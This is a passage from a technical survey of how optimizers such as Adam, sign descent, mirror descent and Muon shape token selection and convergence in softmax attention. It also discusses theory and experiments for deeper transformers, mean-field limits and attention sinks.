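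For linear classifiers, the link between optimizer and norm has been proved. Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data*, show that Adam without the stability constant converges to the largest possible max-norm margin in two-class problems. The proof requires step sizes that decrease to zero but have an infinite sum, β₁ no larger than β₂, and a first gradient with no zero entries. With step sizes proportional to 1/√t, the margin comes within order t^(−1/4) of its maximum, while gradient descent approaches its maximum Euclidean margin only at a logarithmic rate. Fan and colleagues extend the result to many classes, proving rates of t^(−1/2) for sign descent and t^(−1/3) for Adam that don't worsen with the number of classes.

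The stability constant eventually reverses this. Once gradients are much smaller than the constant, the denominator stops changing and Adam behaves like gradient descent with momentum. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by Wang and colleagues (not the sparse-selection paper) that Adam then returns to the Euclidean margin. Fan and colleagues observed both phases in experiments but call the training time needed for the second unrealistically long.

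In the one-input example, with a constant of 10⁻⁸ outside the square root, the changeover comes at a logit gap of about 18. Doubling that gap would take several billion more steps of size 0.01, and p would still point along (1, 0.73) instead of (1, 0.5). If the constant is inside the square root, as in the formula of Zhang and colleagues, the changeover comes at a gap of about 9.

None of these theorems covers softmax attention. A linear classifier has a convex loss, and an example that it gets badly wrong keeps a large gradient. In attention, once the softmax saturates on the wrong token for some input, that input's gradient is almost zero. The optimizer can therefore affect which tokens attention selects, as well as the norm in which the margin is maximized.

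A variant of the earlier failure with inputs A and B shows this. Suppose A's better token has key (1, 0), B's better token has key (−2, 3), and both worse tokens have key (0, 0). Start from p = (5, 0), where B has saturated on its worse token. Under gradient descent, A's gradient is much larger than B's and pushes p further along (1, 0), so B stays wrong forever. Only B affects p₂, and sign descent turns its tiny but correctly signed gradient there into a full step. With steps of 0.01, B's attention crosses over to the better token after about 370 steps, A's stays correct throughout, and p approaches the direction (1, 1), which has the largest max-norm margin for these inputs.

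Sign descent doesn't escape every wrong selection. In the earlier version of the failure, where the key of B's better token was (−2, 1), each full step in p₁ increases the wrong token's lead in B by more than the step in p₂ reduces it.

### Mirror descent on softmax attention

Julistiono and colleagues prove directional convergence on softmax attention for versions of mirror descent. With exponent b, mirror descent raises the absolute value of each entry of W to the power b − 1 (keeping the sign), subtracts η times the gradient, and then undoes the power. With b = 2 this is ordinary gradient descent. Exponents near 1 favour sparse matrices, and large exponents favour entries of similar size.

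As the exponent b grows, the preferred direction approaches the max-norm direction, but the theorem requires b to be finite. Mirror descent also differs from sign descent in speed, because it still adds the shrinking gradient at every step.

The theorem has the same restrictions as the local result for gradient descent, including a frozen v and a start close to the solution's direction. It doesn't need the nearly orthogonal tokens that Vasudeva and colleagues assume, but its rate is slow. For b below 2, the bound on the remaining difference in direction shrinks like (log t)^(1−b), up to constants. At b = 1.1, a million steps reduce this factor only to about 0.77, so the bound guarantees very little for a run of practical length.

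In 100 synthetic trials with exponents of 1.75, 2 and 3, the trained matrix approached the max-margin solution for the exponent used in training, not the solutions for the other two. This is good evidence that the predicted solution is correct even where the convergence rate is uninformative.

In the same paper, transformers with three to six layers trained on film reviews reached a test accuracy of 83.4% to 83.7% with exponent 1.1, compared with 81.1% to 82.2% for gradient descent. The exponent of 1.1 also left fewer large key weights, as the theory suggests, with 18,206 instead of 27,224 above a threshold of 0.06. But an exponent of 3, which favours less sparse weights, also beat gradient descent in two of the three model sizes, so sparsity can't fully explain the higher accuracy.

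### How sign descent comes to attend to noise

Li and colleagues analyze sign descent throughout training in a model with separate key and query matrices and a trained value matrix. All three matrices start from small Gaussian weights of the same scale, and a final linear layer stays fixed.

Each input has two tokens in random order. The signal token is yμ, where y is the label and μ = (1, 0, …, 0). The noise token has Gaussian values with standard deviation σ in a few random coordinates, never the first, and zeros elsewhere. Both tokens act as queries, and the network adds up the two results. For n training inputs in d dimensions, the main conditions are:

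- A noise token has on the order of √d/n² non-zero entries, so noise tokens from different inputs almost never share a coordinate.
- σ is at least of order n³/d^(1/4), which makes a noise token at least on the order of n² times as long as the signal token.
- n is at least of order h⁴, where h is the head dimension, and d is at least a sufficiently large power of n.
- The step size is very small.

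Sign descent favours the noise because each step moves every value weight by η, so the output's response to a token changes by η times the sum of the absolute values of the token's entries. In the main synthetic run, which had 20 inputs and 2,000 dimensions, this sum is 1 for the signal token and about 14 for a noise token with 80 non-zero entries. The network therefore fits each noise token about 14 times as fast as the signal.

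Under gradient descent, the size of a weight's update depends on how many inputs push it in the same direction. All 20 inputs push the signal weight the same way, whereas only one pushes each noise coordinate. With noise tokens of length 2, the response to each noise token grows at 2²/20 = 0.2 times the rate of the response to the signal, assuming the noise tokens don't overlap, which was only roughly true in the run. More training data would lower this ratio, but it would leave the ratio under sign descent unchanged as long as the noise tokens don't overlap.

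The attention weights change in four stages. In the same run, which had 100 query columns and 100 key columns, the stages were:

| Stage | Steps | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–2 | The value weights begin to fit the noise tokens |
| 2 | 2–10 | Matching query and key columns come to respond to each noise token with the same sign |
| 3 | 10–40 | The noise determines how these columns respond to the signal |
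| 4 | 40–2,000 | Attention leaves the signal token, and the remaining signs align |

In Stage 1, the value weights are learned before the key and query weights, even though sign descent changes every weight by the same amount per step. The output depends on an average over many value columns, and their random starting values partly cancel in that average, so a few steps are enough to outweigh them. This supports the early-order view, but the reason differs from gradient descent, where keys and queries lag because their gradients are small.

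**Stage 2.** The gradient of a query column contains the matching key column, and vice versa. If the two respond to a noise token with the same sign, they reinforce each other. If the signs differ, both responses shrink until the smaller one crosses zero, and then both grow. Of the 2,000 combinations of a column pair and a noise token, 1,035 had matching signs at the start and 1,967 by step 10.

In stage 3, a query column's response to the signal takes the sign of the matching key column's response to most noise tokens. The key column's response to the signal takes the opposite sign, so the product of the two signal responses lowers the signal token's attention logit with itself. The attention weight on each token stays close to one half throughout this stage.

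In stage 4, when the noise token supplies the query, the attention on the signal token falls like exp(−ct²) for some constant c. The exponent is quadratic in t because two factors grow at once, as in the example with kq. This attention was near zero by step 150, while the signal token still split its own attention evenly. After that, key columns began to change sign if their response to noise had the opposite sign to their query column's response to the signal. The query columns followed at around step 300.

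The training loss is still of constant size at the end of stage 4, then falls exponentially. Reaching a loss of ε takes on the order of log(1/ε)/(ησN) steps, where N is the number of non-zero entries in a noise token. The theorem also shows that the signal token's attention eventually shifts to the noise token, but according to its formulas, this happens well after the loss first becomes small.

### What the high test loss means

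In the proof, the signed output yf is at most 1 on almost every new input, so the test loss stays above about 0.31 however low the training loss becomes. The paper calls this poor generalization, but a small output can still have the right sign. An appendix shows that the error rate depends on the scale of the starting weights. If the scale is small enough, the signal determines the sign and nearly all predictions are correct. If the scale is larger, but still within the theorem's conditions, the sign depends mostly on the leftover random weights and accuracy is close to chance.

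Attention also behaves differently on new inputs. A new noise token occupies coordinates whose weights training has barely changed, so the layer has not learned to select it. At the larger starting scale, each of the two tokens in a new input receives close to half the attention. The trained layer has memorized particular noise tokens rather than learned a general rule of attending to noise.

The theorem can't show that sign descent generalizes worse than gradient descent, because it assumes such strong noise. If the noise tokens have n² times the norm of the signal, then by the calculation above even gradient descent fits them about n³ times as fast as the signal. The evidence for a difference between the optimizers comes from the experiments, where the noise had only twice the norm of the signal.

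In those experiments, Adam went through nearly the same stages as sign descent, except that its query columns never made the final change of sign. By step 600, attention had almost converged under both methods, while under gradient descent it was just starting to move away from one half. Adam's training loss fell more slowly than exponentially when β₂ was above 0.9, probably because of the same memory of old gradients that slows it in the two-token example. Changing β₁ had little effect.

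In a test on real images, the network learned to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Each of the 2,000 images was dimmed and divided into 16 patches, and noise was added to the 12 outer patches. Gradient descent had a lower test loss than sign descent at every noise level, and Adam also did worse than gradient descent under noise. This supports the synthetic result, with two reservations. Test loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily, and the optimizers had different training settings. The learning rate for gradient descent was raised in steps as the noise increased, while the rates for the other optimizers stayed fixed, and gradient descent made 500 passes over the data instead of 200.

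The proof only partly covers longer inputs. With ten tokens per input, half of them noise, attention under sign descent concentrated on a single noise token in each training input. But extending the proof to different noise tokens within an input requires one of them to outweigh all the others. Li and colleagues also note that gradient descent often fails to reach a low training loss on real language tasks, which makes it hard to compare generalization fairly.

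### Preconditioning and Muon

Adam is a simple case of preconditioning, which means rescaling or mixing the entries of the gradient before taking a step. It rescales each entry separately, while other methods use the structure of the whole weight matrix.

*Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention: Fast Global Convergence via Preconditioning* presents an optimizer called Hera for attention layers that perform linear regression. If the tokens are Gaussian with mean zero and covariance Σ, their softmax-weighted average for a query u tends to ΣWu as the number of tokens tends to infinity. In this limit, softmax attention is a linear function of the query, and the loss depends on a product of matrices. Hera uses the covariance of the tokens entering each layer to change coordinates so that this product has a simple form. It takes gradient steps in the new coordinates and then converts the weights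 back.

The theorem covers Hera-PSD, a variant that trains all layers together. After t steps on n examples, the expected error exceeds the lowest possible error by at most a term that shrinks like exp(−ct) plus a term of order d⁴·log(n)/n. Neither the rate c nor the sample requirement depends on the number of layers. The proof requires a merged key-query matrix, an added penalty on the weights, and a target map whose difference from the identity, multiplied by Σ^½, is symmetric and positive definite.

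The guaranteed convergence is fast partly because Hera avoids token selection. It holds the scale of the attention logits fixed, so attention keeps averaging over many tokens instead of saturating on one. The theorem does not cover AdamW (Adam with a separate weight-decay step) or Muon, which appear only as baselines in a small forecasting experiment. In that experiment, a three-layer model had a mean test error of 0.04 with Hera, 0.27 with Hera-PSD, 1.83 with Muon and 2.22 with AdamW.

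Fan and colleagues study spectral descent, an idealized form of Muon that sets all the non-zero singular values of each matrix update to 1. They prove that for linear classifiers it maximizes the margin in the spectral norm (the largest singular value). In attention, spectral descent would remove the competition between directions described earlier. The directions would all grow at the same rate whether the matrices are merged or separate, which fits the finding in *To Use or not to Use Muon* that all heads learn at the same time.

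### Which guarantees carry over to Adam

As argued earlier, a low loss forces selection when v is frozen and each input has a unique best token. This argument doesn't depend on the optimizer, but whether Adam reaches such a loss remains open.

Results about the direction of convergence need a different norm for sign descent and Adam than for gradient descent. The max-norm is the natural candidate for sign descent, and for Adam when its stability constant is negligible, but the supporting theorems are for linear classifiers. For softmax attention, there is a proof for mirror descent with a finite exponent. Merging the matrices may also make less difference. In the earlier diagonal example, sign descent from equal small starts keeps w₁ and w₂ equal whether the matrices are merged or separate.

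Proofs based on symmetry carry over only partly to sign descent and Adam. Both treat individual weights the same way when positions are swapped. In the sparse selection task of Wang and colleagues, the one-hot key-query matrix would therefore keep a single value on the diagonal of its position block and a single value off it, and attention should still move to the right positions. This relies on exact population gradients, which are zero for many weights. In a finite sample, the gradients for those weights are small but not zero, and sign descent moves those weights by a full step.

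How much noise Adam memorizes depends on the batches. With fresh mini-batches, a weight whose gradient is pure noise drifts by about η√t after t steps, while a weight with a consistent gradient moves by up to ηt. After 10,000 steps, the first weight has moved about 1% as far as the second can. If every step uses the full training set, the noisy gradient keeps the same sign, so both weights can move equally far. Li and colleagues used full batches, so their experiments probably overstate how much noise Adam would memorize when it sees each example only once.

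The local theorems of Tarzanagh and colleagues don't carry over unchanged to sign descent, which can escape a wrong token selection that traps gradient descent. For AdamW, Zhang and colleagues cite Xie and Li (2024), who show that if the weights converge, the limit satisfies the first-order conditions for a minimum under a bound on the largest weight. This result doesn't establish that training converges or which tokens attention would select if it did. The theorems discussed here don't prove either point for Adam, AdamW or Muon on softmax attention.

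## Deeper networks and natural-language data

Almost all the theorems so far cover one attention layer, or two layers trained on synthetic sequences. Language models have dozens of layers, which are trained together on ordinary text and contain more than attention.

### What one layer leaves out

A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so each token's own vector can reach the output without passing through attention. The network can therefore learn which words tend to follow which while attention is still uniform. Residual connections also make optimization easier. *On the Convergence of Gradient Descent on Learning Transformers with Residual Connections* (2025) proves that the error of a suitably initialized one-layer transformer shrinks by a constant factor per step. The factor depends mainly on the smallest and largest singular values of the attention layer's output.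 Without a residual connection, uniform attention over the whole input gives every position the same average, so the output has rank one and its smallest singular value is zero. Adding each token's own vector usually makes that value nonzero.

Feed-forward layers transform each token vector separately and can leave less error for attention to correct, as a fast-learning output can. With many heads, the error that trains one head depends on what the others have learned. With layer normalization, a token can't get a larger logit just by having a longer vector.

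The largest difference is that a later layer's inputs change while it trains. Suppose the input is "start not good" with label −1, and all value and output weights are frozen. In the first layer, "good" attends to "not" with weight p and to "start" with weight 1 − p. The vectors for "not", "good" and "start" initially contribute −1, +1 and 0 to the prediction. Attending to "not" adds −3p to the contribution from "good", and attending to "start" adds nothing, so the vector at "good" contributes 1 − 3p after the first layer.

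Since the label is −1, the second layer's token scores are 1 for "not" and 3p − 1 for "good". Under uniform attention, p is ½ and "good" scores 0.5, so the second layer should select "not". Once p exceeds 2/3, "good" has the higher score and the second layer should select it instead, even though the value weights are frozen.

Which word the second layer's attention comes to favour depends on how fast each layer learns. Suppose the logits of both layers start at zero and train by gradient flow on the loss −yf. If the layers learn at equal rates, the two scores cross at about time 3 and attention favours "good" from about time 7. If the first layer learns 100 times more slowly, the second layer's attention saturates on "not" first. The first layer's gradient is proportional to the second layer's attention on "good", so it nearly vanishes, and the scores don't cross in any practical amount of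 time. A one-layer theorem that took the second layer's initial inputs as fixed would predict "not" in both cases.

### Holding the signal from above constant

In *JoMA*, the successor to *Scan and Snap*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2023) handle depth by assuming that averages involving the gradients backpropagated from the layers above stay constant during training. This is true if only one layer trains, and they argue that it holds approximately in joint training because weights change gradually. In the example above, however, the gradient that reaches the first layer can shrink almost to zero over a long run.

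Their model adds a residual connection and a nonlinear feed-forward layer to attention. If a constant replaces the softmax's normalization and all weights start at zero, the attention logit of token l is

zₗ = ½(v₁ₗ² + v₂ₗ² + …),

where vₖₗ is the weight that hidden unit k of the feed-forward layer gives to token l. This holds because the gradient of zₗ is the sum, over hidden units, of the gradient of vₖₗ times vₖₗ itself. One can then remove attention from the equations and study the feed-forward weights alone. For the real softmax, the relation requires further assumptions, including that average attention stays constant.

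With a linear feed-forward layer, one token's weight grows without bound while the others stay finite. With a nonlinear one, Tian and colleagues simplify the equation for a single hidden unit to

dv/dt ∝ (μ − v)·exp(v²/2) in each entry,

where μ reflects how often each token occurs with the query. The weights now converge to μ, and those of frequent tokens converge first. For μ = (3, 2), the logit gap between the two tokens rises to about 3.8 and then falls to 2.5, so attention first sharpens and then spreads again. The derivation scales μ to length 1, though, and a single hidden unit then can't produce a gap above 0.5. Strong sharpening would need many hidden units or larger weights.

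Tian and colleagues report that models trained on WikiText, along with the pretrained OPT and Pythia models, support their predictions. But the average attention entropy of Pythia-1.4B does not show the later spreading of attention that they predict.

### Infinitely many heads and layers

Another approach, taken by Liu and Herty (2026) in *A Mean-Field Theory of Transformers*, is to let the numbers of tokens, heads and layers all tend to infinity. A probability distribution ρ over head weights (Q, K, V) then replaces the individual heads, and training changes this distribution.

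Their global convergence theorem covers only a single attention layer. In that case the prediction is a fixed term plus the average contribution of the heads. Each head's contribution is a complicated function of its weights, but the average is linear in ρ. Moving 10% of the heads from one setting to another changes the prediction by 10% of the difference between the two settings. A convex loss is therefore convex in ρ as well, so it has no bad local minima. The main conditions are:

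- The loss is a convex function of the average token vector after the layer.
- Attention has no causal mask, so tokens can attend to later ones.
- Training includes weight decay and adds Gaussian noise of strength β to the weights.
- A log-Sobolev inequality holds with the same constant c throughout training. Roughly, the noise must spread the heads through weight space fast enough. Sufficiently strong weight decay guarantees this.

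Training then minimizes the loss plus two penalties, one on large weights and one on concentrating ρ in a small region. After training time s, the distance from the minimum shrinks by a factor of at least exp(2βcs).

Convergence of the loss does not determine which tokens attention selects. Suppose an input has two tokens and the best prediction mixes them equally. The loss is the same whether half the heads attend to one token and half to the other, or every head splits its attention evenly. The penalty on large weights favours the even split, because zero key and query weights already produce it.

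For deep networks, Liu and Herty prove only local convergence, for squared error and training without noise. Their condition concerns the neural tangent kernel, which measures how quickly small weight changes can move the prediction in each direction. Its eigenvalues at the start must lie between two positive numbers λ₀ and Λ. When ρ moves, the kernel may change by at most L times the distance moved, which they assume rather than prove. The initial loss must then be within

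λ₀⁴/(16L(λ₀ + 2ΛL))

of the minimum. For λ₀ = 0.1, Λ = 10 and L = 1, this is about 3 × 10⁻⁷. The proof works by showing that ρ never moves far from where it started, so it can't describe attention that changes from uniform to sharp. The deep model also uses the same distribution of heads at every depth, like a transformer that reuses one layer.

Barboni, de Hoop and colleagues (2026), in *Training Infinitely Deep and Wide Transformers*, had already proved a similar local result with different heads at each depth. They fix K to the identity, which in effect makes Q a merged key-query matrix, and add a trainable bias to the query. They also work out when the kernel condition can hold. Each input defines a function of q, the logarithm of the average of exp(q·x) over the input's tokens x. These functions must be linearly independent even when constant and linear terms are ignored, which is almost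 always true for randomly drawn sets of tokens.

Gao, Cao and colleagues (2024) report a stronger result in *Global Convergence in Training Large-Scale Transformers*. As width and depth tend to infinity, gradient flow with sufficiently small weight decay reaches a global minimum. They assume local smoothness and partial homogeneity, meaning that the network scales in a simple way with some of its parameters. Liu and Herty don't discuss this result and describe global convergence for deep transformers as an open problem. The papers use different assumptions, but they seem to disagree about how much is known. These theorems concern the loss, so they can't confirm or refute a position-selection rule.

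### Early weights on natural text

In *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, Im, Oh and colleagues (2026) study what the weights look like early in training on real text. Their network has L attention layers with residual connections, a causal mask and learned weights for relative position. It has one head per layer, a merged key-query matrix and one-hot tokens, but no feed-forward layers or layer normalization. All weights start at or near zero and train together by full-batch gradient descent.

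Im and colleagues keep only the leading term of each gradient. After s steps of size η, with s larger than a few but sη still small, the weights are approximately:

- **Output matrix:** sη·B, where B records how often one word directly follows another.
- **Each value matrix:** ½(sη)²·ΦᵀBᵀ, where Φ records which words tend to appear anywhere before a given word.
- **Each key-query matrix:** ⅛(sη)⁴·R, where R combines B and Φ to measure how well one word predicts what follows another.

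The powers of sη reflect the order of learning, because the gradient of the value matrix contains the output matrix, and the gradient of the key-query matrix contains both the output and value matrices. This supports the view that the matrices are learned in sequence early in training, here for a network with many layers trained on natural text. The predicted weights are the same in every layer, so the layers start by learning the same associations and differ only later.

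The theorem covers very little training. For three layers and sequences of 200 tokens, it requires the number of steps times the learning rate, sη, to be below about 0.028, which allows five steps at η = 0.005. For the key-query matrix, the error bound after those five steps is more than 1,000 times as large as the predicted term. (R consists of products of word frequencies, so its norm is below 1.) The theorem therefore suggests what the attention weights should look like but doesn't guarantee it, and the evidence that trained weights match the prediction comes from experiments.

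In the main experiment, Im and colleagues used stochastic gradient descent to train a three-layer model on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, using the 3,000 most common words. They measured the cosine similarity between each trained matrix and its predicted leading term. At η = 0.005, the similarity never fell below 0.998 in 100 epochs, or about 3,200 steps. At η = 0.05, it was at least 0.9 after 30 epochs and above 0.7 after 100.

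These values are high for matrices with nine million entries, where unrelated matrices would have a similarity near zero. But frequent words dominate both matrices, so the measure provides little information about rare ones. The model was also still early in learning. At the larger step size, its loss fell from 8.00, equivalent to guessing uniformly among 3,000 words, to 5.35, equivalent to guessing uniformly among about 210.

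Im and colleagues then studied Pythia-1.4B, which has several heads per layer and feed-forward layers and was trained with Adam. They averaged the key-query products over the heads in each layer and converted the result into a table of token pairs. They compared the covariance matrix of this table with that of R, computed from 100,000 samples of web text. Early in training, the two agreed very closely in every layer except the first. The agreement later weakened, starting with the earlier layers.

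This is some evidence that the predicted associations still appear when a model is trained with Adam and has several heads and feed-forward layers. But the test is lenient because the cosine similarity between two covariance matrices can never be negative, and averaging over heads hides what each head does. When Im and colleagues examined individual heads in layers 2, 13 and 24, those in layer 13 diverged from one another soonest.

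### Same loss, same weights, same role

A proof's predictions can match a real training run's loss curve, its weights or attention patterns, or how the network behaves when someone removes or alters the part that the proof describes. A match in one of these doesn't imply a match in the others.

*Query Expansion and Key Specialization in Transformer Attention Geometry* reports on small models whose loss curves reveal little about their attention. The study used AdamW to train 36 models of four to eight layers to predict characters in WikiText-103. The final validation loss was 1.191 when K started as an exact copy of Q and 1.197 when the two started independently, a difference that could be due to chance. But the final alignment between the two matrices was 0.45 in the first case and 0.19 in the second, and this gap was larger in deeper models. In an even stronger case cited by the paper,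 Dong and colleagues (2025) found that transformers with frozen key and query weights remained competitive at language modelling and could still form induction heads.

**Weights and attention patterns.** In the same study, the trend described earlier, in which queries came to use more directions relative to keys, held in all 54 layer trajectories of the small models (each averaged over four random seeds). In public checkpoints of GPT-2, Pythia and SmolLM2 models, however, it appeared in only one of six training runs and in 17 of 116 layers. A trend that holds in every small model may therefore still depend on model size, tokenization or length of training.

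In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) tested a theory of attention sinks. They began with a synthetic task in which each character usually depends only on the one before it. After any of three trigger characters, however, the model must repeat the character that came before the trigger. They trained a one-layer transformer with Adam. Its feed-forward layer learned the ordinary transitions, and its attention head learned the copying. At non-trigger characters, the head used the start token as a sink, and that token's value vector became very small. In their theory, more attention on the start token shrinks its value vector, which in turn draws more attention to the token.

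The theory predicts that the start token's value vector shrinks steadily, that all other tokens give it nearly the same attention logit, and that its lead over other tokens' logits grows logarithmically with training time. All three predictions held in the small model. In checkpoints of OLMo-7B, an open language model, the first two held, but the evidence was inconclusive for logarithmic growth, the same growth law as in the two-token equation.

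The length of the start token's full vector also grew linearly during training in both the small models and the language model. The theory didn't determine whether this should happen. In the small models, the unusually long vectors disappeared when Guo and colleagues replaced Adam with stochastic gradient descent, so a proof about plain gradient descent could easily fail to cover them. Guo and colleagues also found a head in Llama 2-7B that was active on computer code but, on Wikipedia text, attended mainly to a sink. A selection rule proved for one data distribution may therefore describe a head's behavior on only some of its inputs.

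Researchers can also measure a position rule directly during pretraining. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) calculates the share of each head's attention that goes from a token to the one before it. It measures this on ten English stories, at 16 checkpoints, for several random seeds of four Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters. This method can show when previous-token heads form and whether they form in every seed, but not whether the model's predictions depend on them.

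When Guo and colleagues removed the feed-forward layer from their small model, it still copied characters much better than chance, which supports their view that the attention and feed-forward layers do different jobs. The attention sinks disappeared when they replaced the softmax with a function that doesn't force attention weights to add up to one. They discuss making this change in large language models only as a possibility.

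Two interventions described earlier act on training itself. *Query Expansion and Key Specialization in Transformer Attention Geometry* reshaped the key spectrum, and *Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models* raised the learning rate of the keys and queries. Both are causal tests of what makes attention sharp, but neither tests whether the sharper heads perform the function that a theorem predicts for them.

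Im and colleagues came closest to testing this for their predicted weights. In the TinyStories model trained at η = 0.05, they took one matrix at a time, removed its component along the predicted leading term, and measured the loss again.

| Matrix | Lowest similarity to the prediction (η = 0.005) | Loss after removal (η = 0.05, originally 5.349) |
|---|---|---|
| Key-query, layers 1 to 3 | 0.9995 | 5.350, 5.352, 5.361 |
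| Value, layers 1 to 3 | 0.9992 | 6.192, 6.526, 6.520 |
| Output | 0.9985 | 8.287 |

Without the predicted part of the output matrix, the model did worse than uniform guessing. Removing the predicted part of a key-query matrix changed the loss by at most 0.012, although a similarity above 0.7 means that this part made up about half or more of the matrix's squared norm. Im and colleagues expected this small effect because attention receives the smallest updates early in training. The attention weights pointed in the predicted direction but were still too small to matter for the model's predictions. Repeating the test later in training, when attention does more, would show more about its role, but by then the trained weights match the predicted ones less closely.
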